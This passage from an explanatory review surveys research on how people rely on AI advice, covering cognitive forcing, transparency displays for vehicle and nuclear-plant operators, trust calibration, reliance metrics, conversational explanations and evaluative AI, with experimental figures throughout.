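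A bigger problem could be that forcing leads people to reject good advice. If it still lowered accuracy by five points whenever the AI was right, people using the more reliable AI would lose about five correct decisions in exchange for that gain of 0.4. The loss might be smaller, since people may resist an AI less when it is seldom wrong. But forcing clearly suits fallible advice better than very reliable advice, unless missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a good recommendation.

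Employers may not accept the delay. De Jong points out that organisations often buy AI tools to speed up work, and that they can switch to a rival product that offers the same advice without the extra step. Experienced professionals who can judge the advice immediately may also find the step tedious, or resent the suggestion that they need help to think. Beginners, however, may benefit from having to reason alone first.

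Buçinca and colleagues propose systems that make people think before accepting advice only in the small share of cases where the systems predict a real improvement, based on the AI's uncertainty and the user's motivation. That would save time, but it requires good predictions of when a person is about to accept bad advice. De Jong adds that a system that decides how much help each user needs has to judge their competence, and so takes away some of their control over how they work and learn.

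The effect of forcing may also wear off. People who see the same computer warning repeatedly learn to dismiss it automatically, and de Jong expects that they could learn to answer a forcing question just as automatically. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. People could also come to depend on the prompts, reflecting only when prompted and losing the habit of questioning advice when the prompts are gone.

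The experiments can't show how serious these dangers are, because nearly all of them last a single session. Participants in the meal experiment spent about 15 minutes on the whole study, too little time for a forcing step to become routine. Longer studies have followed logistics experts, chess players and others using AI, but they measured trust, reliance or skill and did not test forcing. In June 2026, de Jong still described the long-term effects as an open question, with no field evidence that forcing keeps working after months of daily use. Field evidence is limited in medicine too. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that researchers have studied how clinicians think mainly in experiments and simulations.

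## Why do transparency displays help operators in some control tasks?

Transparency displays for operators have a better record than explanations of AI advice, even without cognitive forcing, which tries to get more out of explanations that people otherwise barely use. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which more transparency brought a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. By contrast, Haag found that adding an explanation to AI advice raised accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations.

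### What the vehicle display adds

The most detailed evidence comes from experiments at the University of Western Australia with the two uncrewed vehicles and the Recommender. On each mission, four map symbols mark conditions such as thunderstorms or traffic, which can change a vehicle's travel time, fuel use or ease of detection. Each symbol has a letter for the factor it changes and a number for the size of the change, and a vehicle is affected only by symbols on its path. The operator has at most a minute to work out these effects and choose a vehicle.

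The researchers built the display at three levels. Each includes everything in the level before it:

| Transparency | What the display adds |
|---|---|
| Low | A table with taller rows for the factors that carry more weight |
| Medium | Labels for the better and poorer vehicle on each factor, and bar charts of the Recommender's final scores |
| High | A symbol for each map effect the Recommender took into account, and the number it added or subtracted |

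Suppose a thunderstorm adds 14 minutes to a 30-minute trip, but the Recommender adds only 10. The medium display shows a bar labelled 40, and the operator has to work out that it should be 44. The high display also shows the thunderstorm symbol and the 10, which the operator can compare directly with the 14 on the map.

### When the aid is more or less reliable

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people 120 missions each. Half the participants used a medium-transparency display and half a high-transparency one. Within each half, the Recommender was right on 65% of missions for some people and 90% for others. After each mission, participants learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

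When the advice was right, the high display made people faster and more accurate than the medium display did. They took 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision instead of 18.0, and rated their workload at 53.0 out of 100 instead of 57.6. Their hit rate, usually the share of right advice that people accept, was 94% instead of 88%.

The high display did not help people reject wrong advice. When the aid was more reliable, people rejected 65% of its wrong advice with the high display and 67% with the medium one. People with the high display rejected 76% when the aid was less reliable, so they may have checked less when they expected fewer errors, as in the research on complacency. But the experiment doesn't show that the high display strengthened this tendency, because the effect of reliability did not differ significantly between the two displays.

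Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protects people from rejecting good advice when an aid is unreliable. With the medium display, the hit rate was lower when the aid was less reliable, but with the high display, reliability made no significant difference. However, a person who accepted the right vehicle still counted as a miss if they misjudged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The high display makes the information much easier to judge, so some of its advantage may come from those judgments rather than from people accepting more good advice.

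### Adding the aid's confidence

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, used the ordinary definition of a hit and found a similar pattern. Each of their 131 students completed 100 missions with the low-transparency display and 100 with the high-transparency one, and had up to 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender was right 75% of the time.

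| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

If the advice is right three times in four, these rates imply that overall accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.5%. People accepted more good advice and about as much bad advice as before, so the display improved their judgement of the advice, which most explanations in the XAI experiments failed to do. If the display had raised acceptance of good and bad advice equally, by five points, accuracy would have risen by only 2.5 points.

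The researchers also report that the high display increased people's bias towards agreeing with the Recommender, which sounds more worrying than it is. They used two standard measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here $H$ is the share of right advice a person accepts, $F$ is the share of wrong advice they accept, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher $d'$ means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower $c$ means a stronger tendency to agree. On average, $d'$ rose from 1.81 to 2.15 and $c$ fell from −0.25 to −0.39. But $c$ falls whenever $H$ rises and $F$ stays the same. If $F$ stays at 28% and $H$ rises from 86% to 91%, $c$ falls from −0.25 to −0.38, even though the person accepts no more wrong advice.

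About half the participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confident, and the advice was right at those rates. This information made no overall difference to accuracy, speed or workload with either display.

People did use it, though. The last column below follows from the other three:

| Stated confidence | Aid right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | People right |
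|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 60% | 87% | 74% | 82% |
| Highly confident | 90% | 91% | 64% | 88% |

When the Recommender was less confident, people took longer, accepted good advice less often and caught more errors. The opposite happened when it was highly confident, and the two shifts roughly cancelled out. On missions where the Recommender was highly confident, people would have done slightly better by accepting every recommendation.

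Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which confidence information did help pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do better by rejecting it. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than a coin toss, so a person has to find the errors case by case.

Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence estimates in a ship-steering task. In another experiment, they told 72 students beforehand which factors the aid considered, such as the rule that a ship giving way should pass behind the other. These students followed the advice more and steered more safely than students in an earlier study. But the researchers had also changed the aid to account for that rule, so the explanation may not have caused all of the improvement.

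### Letting operators choose

Operators might pay more attention to a display they have asked for. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025 by letting people choose for each mission whether to see the high display. In one experiment, 73 people chose after previewing the mission for six seconds. In another, 88 people started with the low display and could switch at any time with one click. Both experiments also included missions where the display was always low or always high.

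People chose the high display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though it appeared immediately and cost nothing. Similarly, 45% of participants in Chan's loan experiment chose to see an explanation. Choices varied widely between people, and 33 of the 161 never chose the high display. In the first experiment, people opened it more often for missions they rated as difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

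Letting people choose when to open the high-transparency display did not improve their decisions. In the first experiment, people accepted 91% of right advice when they could choose, 92% when they always had the high display and 88% when they had the low one. How often they rejected wrong advice did not differ significantly. When they could choose, people opened the high display on only 39% of missions and did almost as well as when they always had it, so they may have opened it where it was most useful. The researchers could not test this, because people opened it on the harder missions, where they were probably more likely to make mistakes anyway.

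In both experiments, people accepted more right advice with the high display, but neither experiment showed a significant overall gain in telling right advice from wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore pooled six of their laboratory's experiments, including these two. On average, the high display helped people tell right advice from wrong, accept more right advice and decide faster, and they reported less workload. It did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice.

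### The wider record

Those experiments all came from one laboratory and used the same task, mostly with students. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments from other settings, grouped by what the operator had to do. In six, people judged proposals, such as which vehicles should defend a base. In five, they supervised a system and took over when necessary, and in the other six they only watched.

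Transparency helped most clearly when people judged proposals or supervised. In one experiment with proposals, people became better at both accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones, unlike in the Australian series. In two others, decisions were more accurate overall. The review found no experiment in which such decisions became less accurate, although Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite one vehicle experiment in which a fuller display led people to accept wrong advice more often. The results for people who only watched were unclear.

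Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Some found an improvement and others found none, partly because researchers measured it in different ways. In one experiment, transparency improved people's scores on a test of what they knew about the situation, but not their ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may measure confidence more than awareness.

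Only two of the experiments found higher workload when the display gave people extra information. In one, the researchers attributed this to the extra text people had to read. In the other, people's eyes rested longer on the display when it contained more symbols. The review counts this as a sign of extra mental work, but it could equally mean that people were using the new information. Another experiment that tracked eye movements found no such change.

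Van de Merwe and colleagues compared the direction of the results and did not calculate an average effect, because some experiments reported too few statistics. Twelve of the 17 experiments tested people who were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

### Nuclear control rooms

Better evidence about experts comes from three experiments with licensed operating crews in a nuclear power plant simulator, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). The first two involved automation, such as controllers, interlocks and protection systems, that controls individual parts of the plant. The transparent version showed automatic activity next to the relevant component on the operators' normal displays and added separate displays for detailed monitoring. In one experiment, the system also gave spoken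 feedback.

Crews with the transparent version responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and achieved more of their goals. They also found the task less complex. In the second experiment, crews rated their own situation awareness higher when the feedback covered both what had failed and why.

The third experiment tested automation that carried out whole procedures during a cold start-up of the plant. Two extra screens showed which step the automation was executing, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Crews with these screens were no better at achieving their goals than crews who had to infer the automation's progress from the state of the plant. Their workload and situation awareness did not change. They also detected fewer deviations and checked system information less often.

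A later report, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), says this demonstrates that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main work. That is plausible, since the crews had to watch both the plant and the automation. Explanations in the nurses' scheduling prototype similarly drew people's gaze away from the shift plan. But the crews reported no extra workload, which counts against overload. The third experiment also differed from the others in its kind of automation and its reliance on separate screens, so we can't tell which difference caused the problem.

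Some automation may work best if people never have to think about it. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which corrects a skidding car faster than its driver could read an explanation. They contrast it with the automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers wrongly assumed that pilots would never need to intervene.

### Why the results differ from those for AI explanations

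The gap between the two fields could come partly from what researchers compare. XAI experiments usually compare an explanation with advice alone, while human-factors experiments often compare a fuller display with a plainer one that already gives some information.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with the vehicle task that allows a closer comparison. In it, 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. A third had no extra display, a third had the medium display and a third had the high one. When they received recommendations, people with either display chose the right vehicle 91% of the time. That was half a standard deviation better than the result for people who saw the advice alone, compared with Haag's 0.09. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.86, so the true advantage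 could be much smaller.

After every mission, people with an extra display had to say whether its information was accurate, while the others watched a blank screen for three seconds. Expecting this question may have made people with the extra display check it more carefully, much like a cognitive forcing step. It may also explain why they took longer over correct decisions (17.8 seconds against 14.2 for people without a display), whereas in the 2024 experiment the high display saved time.

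#### Information that helps with the task itself

The bars in the vehicle display show travel time already adjusted for a storm, so operators don't have to work out the adjustment themselves. This is useful even to someone who ignores the recommendation. A chart of feature weights, by contrast, gives a loan officer no new information about the applicant. If the vehicle display helps because it saves operators this work, it should also help people who receive no recommendation.

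Of the experiments here, only the 2025 one by Gegoff and colleagues tested whether the information in a display is useful in itself. Without recommendations, people with an extra display were right 86% of the time, not significantly more often than people without one. The researchers conclude that the display improves decisions only when it comes with a recommendation. However, its effect did not differ significantly between missions with and without recommendations ($p = 0.28$), so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out that the information is useful in itself.

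People judged the accuracy of the displayed information slightly better without a recommendation (94% compared with 93%). This suggests they looked at it a little more carefully when they had to choose for themselves, but the difference is tiny.

#### Pictures instead of text

Gegoff and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the high-transparency display saved time because it used symbols and bars, whereas other researchers had often used text. None of the vehicle experiments presented the same information both ways, so the suggestion is untested for this task.

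In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a highlighted path than with written directions. But a graphical format isn't enough by itself. In the student drop-out experiment, bar charts of feature weights mostly made people switch to the AI's answer more often. The highlighted path probably worked because people could read it quickly and check it.

#### Predicted outcomes

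Many transparency displays show what will happen if the operator follows the advice, while most AI explanations give reasons for a classification. Predictions may be more useful because an operator chooses between outcomes. However, no experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review isolated the effect of predictions, because every fuller display added them to the reasons.

The distinction is also hard to draw in practice. In the vehicle task, the number of minutes added for a thunderstorm is both a prediction and a reason for the recommendation. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers who used the SAT model put similar information at different levels, sometimes within a single display, and judged the evidence for the model too inconsistent to validate it.

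#### Training and repeated use

Participants in the vehicle experiments watched long training videos, completed 20 practice missions without the aid and then used it for 120 to 200 more, usually with feedback after each one. Many participants in XAI studies see about a dozen cases after a short introduction.

Some direct evidence suggests that practice matters. In the second of the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, each person completed three blocks of 50 missions, and the order of the displays varied between people. The high display had no advantage over the low one in the first block, but in the last block, people with the high display accepted more correct advice, decided faster and better distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice than people with the low one. Each comparison involved only about 58 people, but the results fit the idea that a complex display takes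 time to learn.

The researchers didn't vary the feedback, so how much it contributed is unknown. Feedback alone can't explain the difference between the fields, because Bansal and colleagues also gave feedback after every review and found no benefit from explanations.

#### Checking the advice

The map lets operators verify the Recommender's figures, which few AI explanations allow. But verification doesn't fully explain the benefit, because in the Australian experiments the high-transparency display mostly helped people accept right advice, and verification should also have helped them catch wrong advice.

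One possible reason is that confirming a correct calculation is easier than spotting a faulty one. When every symbol on a vehicle's path also appears on the chart, a glance may reassure an operator who was about to override good advice because of their own arithmetic error. But when the Recommender has overlooked a storm, the operator has to notice that a symbol is missing from the chart. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly. Gegoff and colleagues recommend tracking people's eye movements, or hiding parts of the display until people ask to see them, to find out what they check.

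#### The skill of the operator

The participants in the vehicle task were also good at it before they had help. In the 2024 experiment, they chose the right vehicle on 83% of the practice missions, while the Recommender was right on only 75% of the later ones. In many XAI experiments, the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, so they have less chance of improving on it. This difference could matter a lot, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI. But no vehicle experiment has yet compared operators who are better than the aid with operators who are worse.

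## Do transparency displays bring trust into line with reliability?

Designers want a display to help operators accept good advice and trust the system only as far as it deserves. According to Lee and See, this requires the right overall level of trust, along with resolution and specificity. Resolution means that trust rises and falls with the system's capability, and specificity means that trust applies to a particular function at a particular time.

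Suppose a navigation program is right on 95% of motorway routes and 65% of mountain routes, and a driver plans equally many of each. If the driver expects every route to be right 80% of the time, that matches the program's overall average, but the driver will trust mountain routes too much and motorway routes too little. Functional specificity would mean trusting the program more on motorway routes than on mountain routes. Temporal specificity would mean trusting it less on a night when snow has closed roads that it still lists as open.

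### How trust forms

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A track record is information about performance, while most explanations of AI advice describe process. People often infer performance from process, so they expect good results from a method that looks sensible. That inference fails if the explanation looks just as sensible when the advice is wrong.

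Lee and See argue that people form trust through analogy and feeling as well as analysis. By analogy, people trust an engineer they have never met because they trust the training and regulation behind the job title. Feelings can depend on tone. Lee and See cite research in which dominant users liked software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred gentler wording. Neither tone indicated whether the software was right.

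A display can therefore change trust without anyone reasoning about its content. A tidy chart, for example, may suggest careful engineering. This could explain why people who saw empty explanations of meal recommendations reported about as much trust as people who saw real ones. Relying on such impressions can be reasonable, since nobody can fully analyse a complex system.

### How to count appropriate reliance

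To find out whether trust leads to good decisions, researchers often have people answer alone, show them the advice and let them answer again. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used four measures of what happens next, two of them taken from Schemmer and colleagues:

- Agreement is the share of final answers that match the advice.
- Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer.
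- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person changes to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

Suppose two loan officers, Rosa and Tom, each judge the same 100 applications, and the AI is right on 70 of them. Their first answers are identical:

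| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 50 | 10 |
| First answer wrong | 20 | 20 |

Both officers disagree with the AI on 30 applications and switch to its answer on 17 of them. They never abandon an answer that the AI shares. The only difference is where they switch:

| | Rosa | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected by following right advice (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice (of 10) | 3 | 8 |
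| Agreement | 87% | 87% |
| Switching | 57% | 57% |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | 30% | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 63% | 73% |

Rosa corrects ten mistakes but makes seven new ones, so the advice barely helps her. Tom ends up more accurate than the AI. Measures of agreement and switching don't show this difference.

The relative measures have limits too. They leave out the 20 applications that the officer and the AI both got wrong, although a good explanation might have exposed some of those errors. They also require many cases. If the AI is wrong on three of an experiment's ten decisions, a participant's relative self-reliance depends on at most three answers, so only group averages are very informative.

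### Explanations in conversation

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people rely on an AI more appropriately when they can ask it questions. Online, 306 people each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction from an AI that was right on seven.

One group saw only the prediction. A second group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals. A third got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot. A fourth used a version of that chatbot that also compared the explanations with the three features the participant had named as most important, a step similar to cognitive forcing. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4.

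| | Advice alone | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Chatbot with comparison | GPT-4 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switching | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time spent | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

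Every kind of explanation made people much more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Only the scripted chatbot significantly increased their willingness to follow right advice, and no display significantly changed accuracy. The group using the GPT-4 assistant had the lowest relative self-reliance, significantly below the dashboard group's. However, the researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, so this comparison is less secure than the others.

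Participants using the chatbots had to view at least two explanations per application, so they can't simply have skipped them. People with the GPT-4 assistant spent nearly three times as long on the study as people with advice alone. Some of that time was probably spent waiting for replies, but the extra engagement didn't protect them.

#### Trust and the two kinds of reliance

Reported trust changed much less than behaviour. People with the dashboard or either scripted chatbot rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people with advice alone. But their ratings of its reliability and their overall trust in it did not differ significantly. A designer who looked only at those two ratings would have missed the large rise in overreliance.

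The paper's abstract states that conversation produced better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was significant. He and colleagues also measured understanding more objectively, by how closely the features a participant considered most important matched the ones that mattered most to the AI. On that measure, people with the GPT-4 assistant did worse than everyone else who saw explanations.

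Participants' ratings had opposite correlations with the two kinds of reliance:

| Rating | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is reliable and competent | +0.18 | −0.20 |
| Overall trust in the AI | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| The explanations were useful | +0.23 | −0.30 |
| The explanations helped me understand which features mattered | +0.10 (not significant) | −0.29 |

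People who trusted the AI more were better at using it to correct their own mistakes and worse at resisting its mistakes. We would expect this if trust makes people accept more advice, whether right or wrong. The correlations are weak, and people rated their trust after the task, so their behaviour may have influenced their ratings, as in the car-price experiment.

Trust ratings also reflect how ready people are to trust automation before they see any display. Participants' overall trust in the AI correlated at 0.77 with their general readiness to trust automation. That readiness was associated with lower relative self-reliance (−0.19), but more trusting people aren't always less careful. Lee and See cite an older experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

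He and colleagues suspect that the interfaces created an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling of understanding something better than one does. The GPT-4 group's poor grasp of the important features fits that idea. But the experiment didn't measure the illusion directly, and people may have deferred to the AI just because it always had an answer.

### What questionnaires and substitute tasks miss

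An earlier experiment shows that people can prefer the explanation that helps them less. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether the fat content of a meal in a photograph was above a given percentage. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by listing the main ingredients it had recognised or by showing four plates it classed as similar. If it had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the four plates would reveal the mistake.

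Among the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 65% trusted the AI more when it showed ingredient lists, and 63% preferred that version. But when the AI was wrong, they were right only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar plates. When the AI was right, the two explanations worked about equally well. Choosing the display that most people preferred would therefore have let more of the AI's errors through.

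A second group of 183 people did a proxy task, a substitute for the real decision. They were told the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. This time the preference reversed, with 62% favoring the AI that showed similar plates, and people predicted the AI's answers equally well with either explanation. The proxy task therefore gave no indication that one display would be better for catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because the proxy task requires people to study the explanation, which they can skip when making the real decision. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

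Asking people to think aloud may change what they prefer. When 11 people did the real task while describing their thoughts, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. With so few people, the difference could also be chance.

This experiment also produced one of the better results for explanations themselves. People were right 74% of the time with an explanation and 68% with advice alone ($p = 0.02$). The evidence for a gain is weaker than the $p$-value implies, because only 19 people saw advice alone and the statistical test treated the 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from 84 people.

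Researchers have begun to measure reliance more directly, but they don't agree on how. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018 that used behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, and kept 22 of 729 results. Many of the rest had measured only agreement, switching or accuracy, which either would not distinguish Rosa from Tom or would not show why their results differed.

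The 22 studies used three conceptions of appropriate reliance, so their results are hard to compare. Seven reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that one made it worse, and six reported no clear effect. These counts are not weighted by study size and include interventions other than explanations, but they give little reason to assume that a new display will help. Twenty of the studies tested novices, who may have had little idea how good they were at the task.

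### Knowing one's own ability

To decide when to follow a system, people need to judge their own chances of being right as well as the system's, so even perfectly calibrated trust in the system isn't enough. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation based on a series of experiments, concludes that misjudging the AI's competence can cause overreliance and that misjudging one's own can cause underreliance.

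The evidence about people misjudging themselves comes mainly from *Knowing About Knowing*, which studied the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of less skilled people to overestimate themselves. In the experiment, 249 people answered two sets of six logic questions, with advice from an AI that was right on four questions in each set. After each set, they estimated how many they had got right.

| First set of questions | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
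|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switching | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Relative AI reliance | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 41% | 27% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on the AI. That is plausible, but the way they formed the groups produces part of the pattern. Suppose everyone guesses that they got four questions right. Those who got two right will count as overestimators and those who got six right as underestimators, even if nobody has any insight into their own ability. Wrongly rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, which makes them more likely to count as an overestimator.

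The same problem affects the tutorial that some participants took between the two sets. It gave them four practice questions and explained why their wrong answers were wrong. Afterwards, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves and rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the first group feel superior to the AI. But both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%, as they would have without a tutorial if luck had played a part in their first scores. Neither accuracy nor reliance differed significantly between everyone who took the tutorial and everyone who didn't.

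People estimated their own scores more accurately after the tutorial, though some of that improvement could have the same cause. Explanations highlighting the phrases that most influenced the AI's advice did not improve people's self-assessment or their reliance on the AI.

#### Learning one's limits from an explanation

*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which explanations did improve professionals' self-knowledge. The explanations were charts, shown before the task, of how each feature, such as an apartment's size, generally affected the AI's predictions. They did not explain individual predictions. Participants then decided which cases to delegate to the AI without seeing its predictions, and got no feedback until the end.

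The first experiment asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of four apartments. A prediction counted as right if it was within 10% of the true listing price:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy the agents expected of themselves | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 43.3 | 29.3 |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
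| Average error after delegation | €335,000 | €184,000 |

The agents remained very overconfident, but less so than before, mostly because they expected less of themselves. They also seem to have chosen better which apartments to keep rather than delegate. To check that the agents hadn't simply learned to price apartments from the charts, the researchers made them decide whether to delegate one apartment before seeing any details of it. The explanation did not reduce errors on the apartments that agents kept this way. The agents would still have done better to delegate everything, since the AI's average error was about €114,000.

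The explanation also raised the agents' trust in the AI by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. In the researchers' analysis, this extra trust accounted for about a third of the increase in delegation but did not explain why the agents divided the work better.

When almost everyone is overconfident, anything that lowers confidence will make it more accurate on average. The second experiment therefore tested whether people also became better at telling easy cases from hard ones, which is resolution applied to oneself. People who worked in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans, and 152 of them remained in the final sample. The researchers had already tested the loans on other people to find out which ones were easy:

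| | Accuracy in the earlier test | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Harder loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

The explanation widened the gap in confidence between easier and harder loans from 2.3 to 5.2 points, closer to the 34-point gap in accuracy but still far below it. Confidence also fell on the easier loans, where people were already underconfident, so they underestimated their own accuracy even more. Overall, people delegated 59.1% of loans instead of 53.5%, and the share of correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

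Confidence fell mainly among people who thought the AI's logic differed from their own. A loan officer who sees that the AI gives great weight to something they had ignored may start to doubt their own judgement on such cases. People who saw a close match hardly changed their confidence. But the researchers didn't control who saw a match, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

These explanations may have worked better than most because they came before the decision and weren't given in support of a particular answer. Explanations attached to advice can occasionally help too. In the dermatology experiment, for example, prose explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. Information about the system's confidence is a more direct guide to when to trust it, but the vehicle operators who received it adjusted their reliance without making better decisions overall.

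People benefit from doubting their own judgement after seeing how an AI works only if the AI has learned real patterns. *Knowing (Not) to Know* warns that explanations could mislead people if the model relies on chance patterns in its data. An experienced estate agent who sees the model give weight to an irrelevant feature might lose confidence in a sound judgement and let the AI price an apartment they would have priced better themselves.

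## What can designers and rule-makers do besides explaining more?

The charts that helped estate agents recognise their own limits did not recommend an answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that many decision aids shouldn't either. Miller proposes evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option a person is considering and leaves the choice to them.

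### Leaving out the recommendation

Miller compares a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then defends it, with one called Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and points out reasons for and against it. When Miller polled the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But the experiment with ingredient lists showed that people don't always prefer the display that helps them most.

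In Miller's main example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions, and the system highlights three as likely. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The system lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change as evidence against. The doctor can then select melanoma and see the evidence for and against that. An ordinary explanation would only give reasons for the system's own diagnosis.

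Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. They often use intuition to pick a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea quickly and then looked for evidence against it.

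Evaluative AI is meant for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

#### House prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with a measure called weight of evidence. For an option $h$ and a feature $x$, it is

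$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose 60% of expensive houses are new, compared with 20% of other houses. Being new then adds $\log 3$, or about 1.1, to a house's score for a high price. If 10% of expensive houses and 40% of others have a poor kitchen, a poor kitchen subtracts about 1.4. A new house with a poor kitchen scores about −0.3, which is slight evidence against a high price.

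In the experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against each price range, also without the prediction.

| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence with prediction hidden | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
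| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave a different answer when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. People who saw evidence on every option had significantly better scores than the other groups and took no longer. Still, someone who gave every answer a confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any group.

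The task favoured displays that made people less likely to follow the model, because Le and colleagues chose six houses it got right and six it got wrong. Compared with the recommendation, evidence on every option lowered agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 points and with right ones by 6.6. If $p$ is the model's accuracy and $k$ is the share of those extra rejections of wrong predictions that end in a right answer, the display raises accuracy only when

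$$20.6\,k\,(1-p) > 6.6\,p$$

If every such rejection led to the right answer, the model would have to be right less than about 76% of the time. If half of them did, the limit would be about 61%.

The display also came close to a recommendation, since anyone who added up the evidence could work out which price range the model favoured. In a follow-up experiment, 95 people explained their choices. Some noticed when two price ranges had similar support and fell back on their own knowledge. But for one expensive house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and the participants chose it.

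#### Incomes

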